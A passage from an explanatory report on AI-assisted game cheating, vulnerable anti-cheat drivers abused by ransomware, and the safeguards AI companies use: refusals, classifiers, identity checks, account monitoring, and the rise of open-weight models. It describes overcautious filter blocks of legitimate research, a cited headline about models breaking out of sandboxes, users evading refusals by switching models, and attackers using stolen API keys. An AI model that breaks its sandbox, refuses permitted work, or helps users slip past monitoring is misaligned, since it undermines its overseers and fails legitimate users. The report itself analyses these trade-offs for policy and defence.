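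A cheat may contain code to hide from anti-cheat software, which an ordinary debugger doesn't need. But legitimate software also hides, including anti-cheats, which scramble their own code. OSnews' *How kernel anti-cheats work* describes how they intercept kernel notifications intended for security products. The article calls them "proprietary rootkits", after a kind of malware that conceals itself deep in a system.

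Hardware monitors, which show temperatures and fan speeds, need a driver because ordinary programs can't read most of that information directly. Many used a driver called WinRing0, which had a flaw that let any program on the computer read and write memory through it. Microsoft's antivirus now flags the driver. Microsoft says the warning is valid and names twelve tools it may affect, including MSI Afterburner and OpenRGB. It also explains how to exempt them but recommends against doing so.

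A dangerous driver does differ from a safe one in its code, usually because it fails to check who is making a request. But a missing check is nearly always a mistake, so defenders can learn little about the author from it. An attacker can also load exactly the same file as a PC enthusiast, in which case only the use differs. Some defenders go by the driver's signature instead. *Forbidden driver error message and blocked drivers*, a help page from the competitive gaming platform FACEIT, explains that FACEIT's anti-cheat blocks a driver used by the program Fan Control because cheat software carries the same signing certificate.

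A single-player mod, a player-made change to a game, can contain the same code as a multiplayer cheat. Gaming Accessibility's *4 Essential Motor Accessibility Mods for PC Games* (2026) recommends a mod that adds a pause button to Elden Ring when it is played offline. The American Foundation for the Blind's *A11y Gaming* (2026) reports that blind players demonstrated mods for the action game Hades, written with Claude Code. The mods reduce the damage from magma pools and floor traps, which sighted players can avoid more easily. In a competitive game, reducing the damage you take would be cheating. The difference here is the target, because Hades has no other players to harm. If a game can be played both alone and online, the difference is how the mod is used.

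A console exploit for running Linux and one for piracy may be identical until the owner gains control of the machine. After that, the Linux project has to start Linux, while the piracy project has to defeat the check that a game was paid for. The manufacturer has authorized neither, so the difference is in what they are used for. Helping to find the flaw helps both, which is why pirates hoped to benefit from Nguyen's PlayStation 5 Linux project.

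### The Tower of Fantasy driver

Attackers can also misuse protective software. Tower of Fantasy, an online role-playing game from the Chinese developer Hotta Studio, came with a kernel-level anti-cheat driver called GameDriverX64. NIST's *CVE-2025-61155 Detail* (2025), the US government's public record of a flaw in the driver, reports that any ordinary program could send the driver requests, which it carried out in the kernel without checking who had sent them. An attacker could use the driver to shut down any program, including security software, without administrator rights.

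An anti-cheat presumably needs to shut down programs so that it can close a cheat. The driver was dangerous because it didn't check that shutdown requests came from the game's own software. A version without this flaw could contain the same shutdown code, plus that check.

This ability is valuable to ransomware gangs, who want to turn off a victim's antivirus before encrypting files. *Interlock Ransomware* (Deveraturda, Betts and colleagues, 2026), a report for the security company Fortinet, connected the driver to attacks by the Interlock gang. The victims didn't need to play Tower of Fantasy, because the intruders could bring the driver with them. The official record also links to a researcher's GitHub advisory, which is dual use as well. Hotta needed such information to repair the driver, but attackers could learn from it too.

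Attackers were doing this before AI could help them much. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Actor Abuses Genshin Impact Anti-Cheat Driver to Kill Antivirus* described a similar case in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The driver was easy to obtain, and others had already published well-made demonstrations of how to misuse it. The problem persists. In July 2026, the CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple local privilege escalation vulnerabilities in Little Orbits GameFirst Anti-Cheat* warned of flaws in another anti-cheat driver that let an attacker write to kernel memory and take over the machine.

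ThaiCERT's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group Uses GentleKiller Tool to Exploit Driver Vulnerabilities* describes a tool that a ransomware group uses to disable security software. The tool has at least eight variants, some disguised as anti-cheat and others as Kaspersky's security software. The anti-cheat disguise is plausible because real anti-cheats also load drivers and watch other programs. Someone who asks an AI model for a driver that can shut down any program might be writing an anti-cheat, an antivirus product or ransomware.

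### Judging one request at a time

Most of a large cheat is ordinary programming. A commercial one needs menus, settings, graphics, and ways to install updates and take payments, all of which are common in legitimate software. Only a few parts are specific to cheating, chiefly those that find the game's hidden data and avoid the anti-cheat. A model that evaluates each request separately would have no good reason to refuse most of the requests needed to build a cheat.

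Refusing at the slightest suspicion would mostly affect people with legitimate requests, because harmful requests are probably a small minority. If 100 of every 10,000 requests for low-level code were harmful, a filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly stopped 5% of the rest would block 90 harmful requests and 495 legitimate ones. About 85% of its refusals would be mistakes. The refusals in SRE-Bench were mistakes of this kind, because its programs were built for the benchmark and analysing them could not have harmed anyone.

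A coding agent can often read all the files in a project, while a chatbot may receive only a pasted fragment, so the agent is more likely to notice that the target is a live multiplayer game. But the company behind a model may still see only part of the work, as with the Counter-Strike 2 cheat, to which two companies' models reportedly contributed. A user's explanation is also weak evidence, since anyone can claim to be a researcher.

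Even the complete project may not show whether code is harmful or legitimate. The Aalborg students built a full Call of Duty cheat for their master's thesis. A criminal seller's cheat would have had the same code and target and differed only in how it was used.

Some evidence suggests that refusals have been a weak barrier in practice. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, found that mid-2025 models rarely refused and that their code helped novices get further with simple attacks.

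### Where the law draws the line

US law mainly addresses whether someone bypassed a protection, and only then why. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally bans circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress included some permanent exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years. Anyone seeking a temporary exemption must show that the ban is probably harming lawful uses. Officials may limit an exemption "by reference to the use or user" (Federal Register, 2024), so the same code can be lawful in a museum but unlawful in a player's home.

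The law firm Finnegan lists exemptions for good-faith security research, repairing many consumer devices, and preserving games whose servers have shut down. The rules for consoles are narrower, and people may break a console's protections only for preservation or to repair or replace its disc drive. TechSpot notes that they must restore the protections after a repair and that consoles without a disc drive aren't covered. Installing Linux on a PlayStation 5 seems to fall outside these exemptions, as piracy does, though few people would consider the two equally harmful.

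Players with physical disabilities used to have a DMCA exemption that let them get past a game's protections to use alternative controls. Nobody petitioned to renew it for the 2024 round, so it apparently lapsed. In the same round, the Copyright Office refused a broader exemption for game preservation. infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office Rejects DMCA Exemption to Support Game Preservation* (2024) reports that the Entertainment Software Association, which represents the games industry, welcomed the decision as confirmation that the current level of preservation was appropriate. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office also turned down an exemption for research into the security of AI systems.

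The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, and says it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have challenged. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. The resulting exemptions will apply from October 2027 to October 2030.

The temporary exemptions cover the act of getting past a protection, but section 1201 separately bans supplying tools for it, which matters more to cheat sellers. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a US appeals court held that players who used Glider, a bot that played World of Warcraft unattended, broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. Glider's maker was still liable for selling a tool that got past Blizzard's anti-cheat, so the ruling depended more on how the bot avoided detection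 than on what it did in the game.

Datel's cheats for a handheld PlayStation changed values in a game's working memory but left its code alone. In *Sony v. Datel* (2024), the European Union's highest court ruled that changing these values did not in itself infringe the copyright in the program. Contracts and other laws still apply to cheating.

South Korea has a criminal law aimed specifically at cheats. Its Game Industry Promotion Act targets people who distribute unapproved programs meant to disrupt a game's normal operation, or who make them for distribution. Insider Gaming reports a penalty of up to five years in prison or a large fine, but describes the offence too broadly as cheating. Under the Act's wording, purpose and distribution matter more than programming technique, so a memory-reading tool for research would be treated differently from the same tool in a cheat shop.

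None of these rules was written with AI models in mind. It remains unclear whether a company legally supplies a circumvention tool when its model writes one on request. The rules also depend on facts that often emerge only after the program is written, such as whether somebody sold it, so those facts are often unavailable when a model responds to the request.

### What the same person could do without AI

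The case for restricting AI help depends on how much difference that help makes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures uplift by comparing having an assistant with safeguards to having no assistant. The paper's example concerns dangerous pathogens, but the same comparison works for cheats.

Suppose 1,000 people try to make a cheat for a particular game. Without AI, 20 succeed. With an unrestricted model, 100 do, and with a restricted one, 40 do. The restricted model therefore adds 20 cheats, and the restrictions prevent 60. Whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends on how many cheats matter and how many legitimate projects the restrictions also stop.

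The paper also treats the chance of success as depending on how long a person is willing to work. This weakens the common argument that everything is already on the internet. Forum posts that take six months to understand are much less help than an agent that finishes in an evening, even if both provide the same information.

Restrictions are most justified where a beginner would fail without AI help. Sperisen and colleagues write that unskilled attackers used to need code from better programmers even to exploit known flaws, and that Claude Code can now write and run that code for them. Beginners also cannot find unpublished flaws by searching the web. If a model finds one in a signed driver, the damage may extend well beyond games.

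An AI's refusal to help does less good when a finished product is already available. Somebody who only wants to win at Call of Duty can buy a cheat. The ransomware gang that used Genshin Impact's driver had public demonstrations to work from. Refusing to explain that driver today would protect few people, though refusing to find another vulnerable driver to replace it might protect more.

Legitimate users also differ in how much they need AI. Experienced security researchers and modders can usually work without it, though more slowly. Preservationists can reconstruct a discontinued game's missing server by hand, but their time is limited, so they would probably save fewer games without AI.

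Some disabled players have much more to lose. GAconf's *Rashad Naqeeb*, a profile from a conference on game accessibility, describes a blind player who couldn't write even the simplest program before January 2026. Using Claude Code, he has since made two complex strategy games, Against the Storm and Oxygen Not Included, fully playable by blind people for the first time. Both had been on sale for years. Without AI, he could have learned to program or waited for someone else to do the work, but neither would have made the games playable for him this year.

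AFB also says coding agents could be very valuable because many more people can now try to fix inaccessible software themselves. Eggert, in *Band-aid accessibility*, is less enthusiastic about the trend, though he firmly supports anyone who removes barriers this way. He sympathizes with worries that such projects may not last and that developers will do less if disabled people can patch a program afterwards. Those worries are good reasons for studios to make their games accessible, but they don't justify refusing to help people whose games are inaccessible now.

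Restrictions based on a user's lack of skill would therefore affect people like Naqeeb as much as beginners who want to cheat. The software a user wants to modify is a better guide to whether the request is harmful. Naqeeb's games can be played alone, and his mods don't need to hide from an anti-cheat. The same is true of most single-player mods and of mods for games whose servers have closed. By contrast, few people have a good reason to seek help evading the anti-cheat of a live multiplayer game. Those who do are mainly anti-cheat developers and academic researchers, who could often prove who they are.

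Disabled players of competitive games are harder to accommodate. Software that turns eye movements into mouse movements moves the mouse for the player, as an aimbot does. Interception is a program that can intercept and alter keyboard and mouse input, and FACEIT requires players to uninstall it whatever they use it for. An AI model can't determine which aids a particular game should allow, so the studio would have to publish a list.

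Harmful analysis of driver flaws is even harder to tell from legitimate work, because a manufacturer checking its own product needs the same analysis as an attacker. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that nobody can now restrict powerful offensive AI to well-meaning users. If that is right, refusing to analyse drivers would slow down manufacturers who follow the rules, while attackers would increasingly find the same help elsewhere.

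## What can AI companies do, and how far do open-weight models undercut it?

AI companies can refuse a request, hand it to a weaker model, check who is asking, or watch accounts for signs of abuse. Anthropic does all of these and has described them in enough detail to show how they apply to game cheats. These safeguards hinder some attackers and quite a few honest people. The main objection is that a blocked user can switch to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter.

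### Do the rules mention cheats?

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not mention games or cheats. (It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents.) Some of its general bans could cover a cheat, however. Users may not bypass security controls or monitoring tools without authorization, or circumvent the terms of other platforms. The second ban seems to cover most cheats for online games, because those games' terms generally forbid cheating.

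Anthropic allows security research and tool development on systems the user owns, if the activity is lawful. A cheater owns his PC but not the studio's servers or its anti-cheat, so this exemption probably wouldn't protect him. It is more useful to someone studying their own console, although US law often forbids breaking the console's protections.

A written rule mainly gives Anthropic grounds to warn users, limit what they can do or close their accounts, since it doesn't stop anyone by itself.

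In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 should and shouldn't stop. The list puts "game modding and cheating" outside the filters' scope, along with web scraping and other topics. Anthropic has separate filters for some of these topics and doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say which group cheating belongs to. Using the model to write a cheat can therefore break the usage policy without triggering the cybersecurity filters.

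Some of the work behind an advanced cheat does fall within their scope, though.

| Kind of work | Anthropic's category | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Modding games or cheating in them | Out of scope | Ignore it |
| Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Benign | Allow it |
| Finding flaws that other available models can find | Low-risk dual use | Often allow it, but still block a large share |
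| Finding flaws that other models can't, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges | High-risk dual use | Block it |
| Writing rootkits, hiding from antivirus software | Prohibited | Block it |

A cheat that runs as an ordinary program and reads the game's memory mostly takes the kinds of work in the first two rows. The filters are more likely to interrupt someone building a kernel cheat, because abusing a driver's flaw takes an exploit, and code that hides in the kernel looks much like a rootkit. Anthropic's examples of security software are antivirus and similar products, so it is unclear whether hiding from an anti-cheat counts. Breaking into a console takes exploits at every stage, so it should be the hardest of these projects to do with Fable, even for someone who only wants to run Linux.

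AI companies have a reasonable case for leaving cheats out. Cheats spoil matches, which is much less serious than the hospital shutdowns ransomware can cause. A filter for cheats would also wrongly block some requests, many of them from modders and from disabled players who adapt single-player games.

### Refusals and filters

Trained refusals are the oldest of these measures. During training, a company rewards the model for declining certain kinds of request, and the model then tends to decline similar ones. It does not follow a fixed rule, so it may refuse one request and accept another that differs only slightly.

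In RAND's randomised trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those, roughly 16 people or one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues describe the effect as a loss of efficiency, which is much milder than preventing an attack. A 20-minute delay matters little to a cheat seller who spends months on a product. It could matter more to a beginner on the first evening, when the same trial suggests that AI helps most.

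Since that trial, Anthropic has relied more on filters it calls classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor the conversation and intervene when it looks dangerous. When Fable's cybersecurity filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Honest users can keep working, but malicious users also still have access to a strong coding model. Opus 4.8, which spent eight days extending Suiche's Windows kernel, does have cybersecurity safeguards of its own.

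The filters did well in tests of cyberattacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks in Anthropic's internal evaluation. An outside partner made single harmful requests using 30 publicly known techniques for defeating safeguards, and Fable complied with none. But the internal evaluation included no attempts to evade the filters, and a single request is easier to judge than a project that lasts for weeks. Neither result provides much evidence about ordinary cheats, which the filters aren't meant to stop.

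Anthropic achieves this partly by deliberately blocking more than necessary. It sets the filters with what it calls a safety margin, so a request has to look clearly harmless to get through. The margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it covers other subjects besides cybersecurity.

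An average over all users can hide a serious problem for a few of them. If 3% of sessions involved low-level or security work and the filters interrupted two thirds of those, the overall rate would be only 2%. The best public evidence about such users comes from SRE-Bench, where 31% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced no score, mostly because of refusals. Security researchers have complained about Anthropic's model too. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Suiche found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. Fable 5 had written him an entire Windows kernel, so the filters were evidently not reacting to how low-level the code was.

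Blocking also disrupts long projects. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that one suspicious passage in a Claude session could cause later, harmless messages to be blocked, forcing researchers to start over. Somebody reverse-engineering a driver would then lose whatever the agent had worked out so far.

The filters have since become less intrusive. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. If that is right, and people were making similar requests, at least 600 of every 1,000 earlier blocks gave no useful protection. Many of the other 400 may also have been mistakes, but Anthropic has not published a rate of wrongful blocking for them.

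### Checking who is asking

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful exploits differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. It therefore blocks exploit writing for the general public and lifts some restrictions for people who prove who they are.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, covers analyzing malware, designing detection methods, and checking whether suspected flaws are real. Individuals can apply with a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer in two days. Writing exploits requires Red Team Access, which is only for organizations and allows up to 75 users each. Anthropic aims to answer those applications in two weeks, but reviews currently take longer. The top level is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications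 with the US government. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

Approval can be quick. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton describes being blocked in Claude Code, applying to an earlier version of the programme and being approved a few days later.

The levels would suit some people in this field better than others. An anti-cheat team that studies cheats and designs ways to detect them seems to fit Defense Access. If it also wanted to write kernel exploits to test its defences, it would need Red Team Access, which requires background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. A large publisher may have all this, but a studio of 20 people probably doesn't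 and would have to hire a testing firm that does. Somebody like Jordy, who reported the PlayStation 5 flaw through Sony's bounty programme, could apply for Defense Access as a bounty hunter. Andy Nguyen, who wanted to use such a flaw to run Linux, would not be able to get help with the exploit as an individual.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. It began with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber and set aside $10 million in credits for defenders. In April it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets to use them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In May it began rolling out a successor, which it announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*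 (2026).

GPT-5.4-Cyber adds the ability to analyse compiled software without its source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Cheat developers need that ability, and one with no criminal record could probably pass an identity check, because a passport proves only his name. The company would then monitor his work under that name, which ought to deter a professional seller more than a curious student.

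Some companies also keep their strongest models from the public. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are the same underneath, but Mythos has fewer restrictions. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, and organizations can now apply for Mythos through the verification programme. Anthropic also lets business customers outside the programme use Mythos 5.2 in a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the fixes. This limits what the model can be used for as well as who can use it, and it seems a good way to let studios and driver makers benefit from the model without giving them a general-purpose attack tool.

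Withholding only the best model would achieve little. Pogorelec reports that when Anthropic tested whether models could find 1,829 already published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%. If the two models found largely the same flaws, an attacker with an unrestricted Opus would have missed only about 150 of those that Mythos found. How well restricted release works therefore depends on the filters on the next-best models.

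### What account monitoring finds

Companies can monitor for misuse after the model has answered. This interrupts honest users less than a filter does, but companies act late and have to inspect private conversations.

Anthropic now uses Claude for some of its misuse checks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts the model after each response to assess whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger checking method classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations.

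If 1,000 conversations in a million were harmful, the system would catch 780 of them but also flag 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,990, so about 93% of its flags would be mistakes. That would be intolerable in a filter that blocks people, but it is acceptable for selecting conversations for closer review, especially as the priority scores put the worst first. The 78% catch rate also comes from a comparison with another AI system, so it won't reflect any kind of misuse that both systems overlook.

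Published threat reports show some of what monitoring has caught. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who sold ready-made ransomware and relied on Claude for the technical work. Anthropic concluded that people with few technical skills were now building ransomware that would once have taken years of training. The report also describes an extortionist who used Claude Code against at least 17 organizations in about a month. Anthropic banned the accounts and started work on a filter for that type of activity, which may protect future targets, but these organizations had already been harmed.

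The ransomware seller is the closest parallel to a cheat seller, because both can supply many customers who couldn't make the product themselves. Closing the seller's account does more good than refusing any one customer.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to classify. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and 84% had sought help with avoiding detection. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. Filters that look for signs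 of expertise would therefore miss many high-risk users.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. One group had Claude search for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and part of this operation produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, but at least one of them wasn't a beginner. He had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

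A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. Cheat sellers go through the same cycle with anti-cheat makers, but they should find it harder to automate because delayed bans give an agent little to learn from. The case does show that criminals and spies have used agents for the kind of repair work that takes up so much of a cheat developer's time.

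Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used Fable or Mythos. It partly credits the models' safeguards, but Fable 5 only came out in June, so the report covers less than three months of its use. A criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, which is stronger evidence for restricted release.

Stolen credentials weaken account bans. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model. The activity appears under the victim's name, so closing the account hurts the victim while the attacker moves on to another key. This is probably why members of the verification programme must replace their keys at least every seven days, and why Anthropic is about to stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access.

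The September report covers seven kinds of harm, and game cheating isn't one of them. If an AI company wanted to act against cheats, it would do better to start with monitoring than with filters. A single request about a game's memory could come from a modder, but a seller's account would show months of repairs to a cheat after every update to the same online game, along with a payment system and customer complaints. The company could close the account and warn the studio, with little effect on people who use it for single-player mods. It would still have to decide that cheats justify the time of investigators who also handle espionage and ransomware.

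### How far behind are open-weight models?

None of these measures works properly on an open-weight model. Its developer can't watch how people use it on their own machines, close their accounts or withdraw it after release. The developer can train it to refuse, but anyone who has the files can often undo that training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Antipov reports that the maker of the Counter-Strike 2 cheat turned to DeepSeek's model whenever Claude refused.

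In that mid-2026 analysis, AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. The tests were 70 short security tasks, some involving reverse engineering, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI concluded that the open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

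| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to on short tasks | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Equal to on the 32-step attack | Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Average cost of a task that both models always solved | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

The range of four to seven months understates DeepSeek's lag, because on the long attack DeepSeek did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't the best of its time. AISI gives less weight to the long attacks, since it has fewer of them. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than they look. Refusals had little effect on the tests.

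AISI also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were a large step up in April 2026. A later estimate by the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), is at the upper end of AISI's range, so the gap may have stopped shrinking. That estimate would put the best open-weight models of October at about the level of closed models from March or April.

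In RAND's follow-up, an agent running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved every challenge. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, so an open-weight model could probably have solved at least some of those challenges by June.

A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, because that difference depends on how fast the leaders improve. AISI earlier estimated that the length of task a model could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind could handle tasks about 40% as long as the leader's. If the length doubles every two and a half months, as more recent results suggest, that figure falls to about 19%. Open-weight models can therefore stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in ability.

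Progress in open-weight models also loosens the safeguards on closed ones. Anthropic tries to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and prefers to allow the rest so that defenders can fix them. As open-weight models improve, more flaws become ones it would allow Fable to find. Anthropic proposes to rate failures of its safeguards by the same standard. In its example, a failure that let a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in 2021, when no tool could find it, but would rate zero today because every security scanner can. This approach is sensible, since refusing what is freely available elsewhere mostly hurts honest users. But it means that the makers of open-weight models partly decide how much protection the filters on closed models provide.

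### The attempt to repeat the Apple exploit

The hardest published test of an open-weight model in this area is an attempt to rebuild the exploit that specialists had made for Apple's M5 with help from Mythos Preview. In *Calif MIE, Part I*, Suiche (2026) gave the job to an agent running Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 43 hours of work over five days, the agent showed that it could change some data in the kernel's memory and read some of it, but it never gained full control of the system.

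Kimi had a large advantage over the original team because it started with details of the kernel flaw and of a second flaw that leaks information. The specialists and Mythos Preview had to find their flaws first, and they had a finished exploit in five days. However, Kimi worked mainly in a virtual machine, which made one step harder than on a real computer. That step depended partly on luck, and Kimi was stuck on it for two days.

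Suiche, an experienced security researcher, also gave the agent some help as a reviewer. He told it to think harder, pointed it to the crash logs and called one approach a dead end. Recognising a dead end is a technical judgement that a beginner would have had trouble making, although according to the post Suiche did not steer the technical choices. The agent wrote the post, so its claim there that the remaining work needs no new insight deserves little weight.

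The attempt didn't produce a finished exploit, but it is evidence that an expert can use an open-weight model to do a lot of advanced kernel work on a known flaw. It doesn't show that such a model can find the flaw, finish the exploit, or do either for a novice.

The post also suggests that safeguards can hinder legitimate research. It says the same project would have failed early on an Anthropic or OpenAI model because the companies' safeguards would have blocked the analysis. If so, American companies' safeguards are leading some legitimate researchers to use Chinese models.

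### What a delay is worth

Open-weight models reduce the value of safeguards, but don't eliminate it as long as they are weaker than closed models. In the earlier example, restrictions on a model cut the number of people who succeed in making a cheat from 100 to 40. If an unrestricted open-weight model would let 70 succeed and everybody switched to it, the restrictions would stop 30 people instead of 60. If the open-weight model were as good as the closed one, the restrictions would stop nobody.

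Not everybody switches to open-weight models. Anthropic banned those 832 accounts during a year in which such models were freely available, and criminals go to some trouble to steal access to Claude. This suggests that open-weight models weren't a perfect substitute, though it doesn't prove that the criminals thought Claude was much better, because stolen keys also provide free computing power and a false identity. Many open-weight models are also too large for a gaming PC, so an ordinary user would have to rent one from a hosting company, which could monitor its customers.

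The usual argument for safeguards is that even a delay gives defenders time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare, before people with open-weight models reach the same level. A new window opens with each generation of closed models.

This argument is a good one when somebody can fix the flaw. If a company took two months to find and repair a flaw, and nearly all its users installed the update within two more, a lead of six and a half months would leave ten weeks to spare, while a lead of four months would leave none. Console makers are well placed to use the time because they can require the latest firmware for new games.

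But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. The agent in *Patch-to-PoC* could already identify a flaw from its fix using a model from late 2025, and open-weight models are probably that capable by now. The delay therefore protects people who install updates quickly much more than it protects everyone else.

It also helps less with drivers, which matter most to cheat makers, because old signed versions stay usable until Windows or the anti-cheat blocks them. And the window helps only if somebody uses it to look for flaws. The manufacturers of obscure drivers may never do so, and then the first person to find a flaw could be a cheat seller using an open-weight model in the seventh month.

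Many cheats don't rely on a flaw, including those that read a game's memory through ordinary Windows functions or a DMA card. A studio can try to detect these cheats or limit what they reveal, but it has nothing to patch. If, for example, safeguards prevent ten new cheats a month and open-weight models catch up after six months, the studio is spared 60 cheats, but from the seventh month it faces as many new ones as it would have without the safeguards. By contrast, if a maker repairs a flaw during those six months and the vulnerable versions of its software can no longer run, the flaw stays closed after open-weight models catch up.

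For cheats, the length of the delay depends on the work involved. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two models that did best at reverse-engineering the small games in SRE-Bench, both date from autumn 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate also holds for games, an open-weight model should match them in spring 2027. Until then, safeguards on the leading closed models may hinder someone who wants to analyse an unfamiliar game.

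For repairs, however, open-weight models may do about as well as closed ones. When Yang and colleagues had models update Linux drivers, code from the open-weight DeepSeek Flash compiled about as often as code from the two closed models they tested. If cheats are no harder to repair than those drivers, an established seller loses little by using an open-weight model for repairs today.

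## What can game studios and the makers of operating systems and hardware do?

Safeguards on AI models do little to stop a cheat seller who uses a downloaded model. Game studios and the makers of Windows, motherboards and processors can still make cheats less useful, harder to run or easier to detect. Some defences mainly use up a cheat developer's time, so they weaken as AI does more of the work. Others keep information off the player's PC or block access to it, and faster coding helps a cheat developer much less against these.

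### What the server can withhold and check

A cheater controls his own PC but not the studio's server, which passes information between players. If the server sends an opponent's position only when that opponent is about to come into view, a cheat that shows players through walls can't show him at other times. This is true whether a skilled developer or an AI model wrote the cheat, because the PC hasn't received the opponent's position.

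The server still has to send each position slightly early, so a cheat can expose an opponent who is waiting just behind a corner. The game also needs a rough position to play the sound of footsteps behind a wall. On open maps, where players can see a long way, the server can withhold less. It also needs computing power to keep checking whether each player might see each of the others, which means 90 combinations for ten players and 9,900 for 100.

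Studios can also have the server work out what happens in the game. If the official record of a player's health is on the server, a cheat that changes the number on the PC changes only the display. The server can reject impossible movements and shots through solid walls. But an aimbot can send the same movements and shots as a very good player, so the studio needs another way to tell the two apart.

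### Behaviour analysis in Arc Raiders

Embark Studios protects its shooter Arc Raiders with both a kernel-level product, Easy Anti-Cheat, and machine-learning models trained on a constant stream of data about what players do (*Ensuring Fair Play*, 2026). Some of the models analyse only players' inputs, and Embark considers this analysis one of its most effective tools. It developed these models with Anybrain, the anti-cheat company that surveyed developers about cheating.

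This type of analysis can catch a cheat that only one person has. It also limits how much a careful cheater can gain, because an aimbot that has to look human can't aim much better than a human. It is weaker against someone who uses a cheat to see through walls but otherwise plays normally. Embark engineer Tom van Dijck warns that AI-assisted aimbots evade traditional detection, according to Insider Gaming. Embark still considers kernel-level detection necessary, because most commercial cheats operate in the kernel, and it is testing a new kernel-level product.

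The main danger is banning honest players. Suppose a game has a million players, 1% of whom cheat, and the models catch 90% of the cheaters but wrongly flag one honest player in 1,000. The studio would ban 9,000 cheaters and 990 honest players, so about one ban in ten would be wrong. Embark has published no detection or error rates for its system. FRVR reports that many Arc Raiders players say Embark banned them unfairly, while the studio's chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, believes the system works properly.

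Embark has a staff member review every appeal, which is a good safeguard but takes a lot of staff time. If a third of the 15,000 accounts it banned on one day in August had appealed, and each review had taken ten minutes, staff would have spent more than 800 hours on them.

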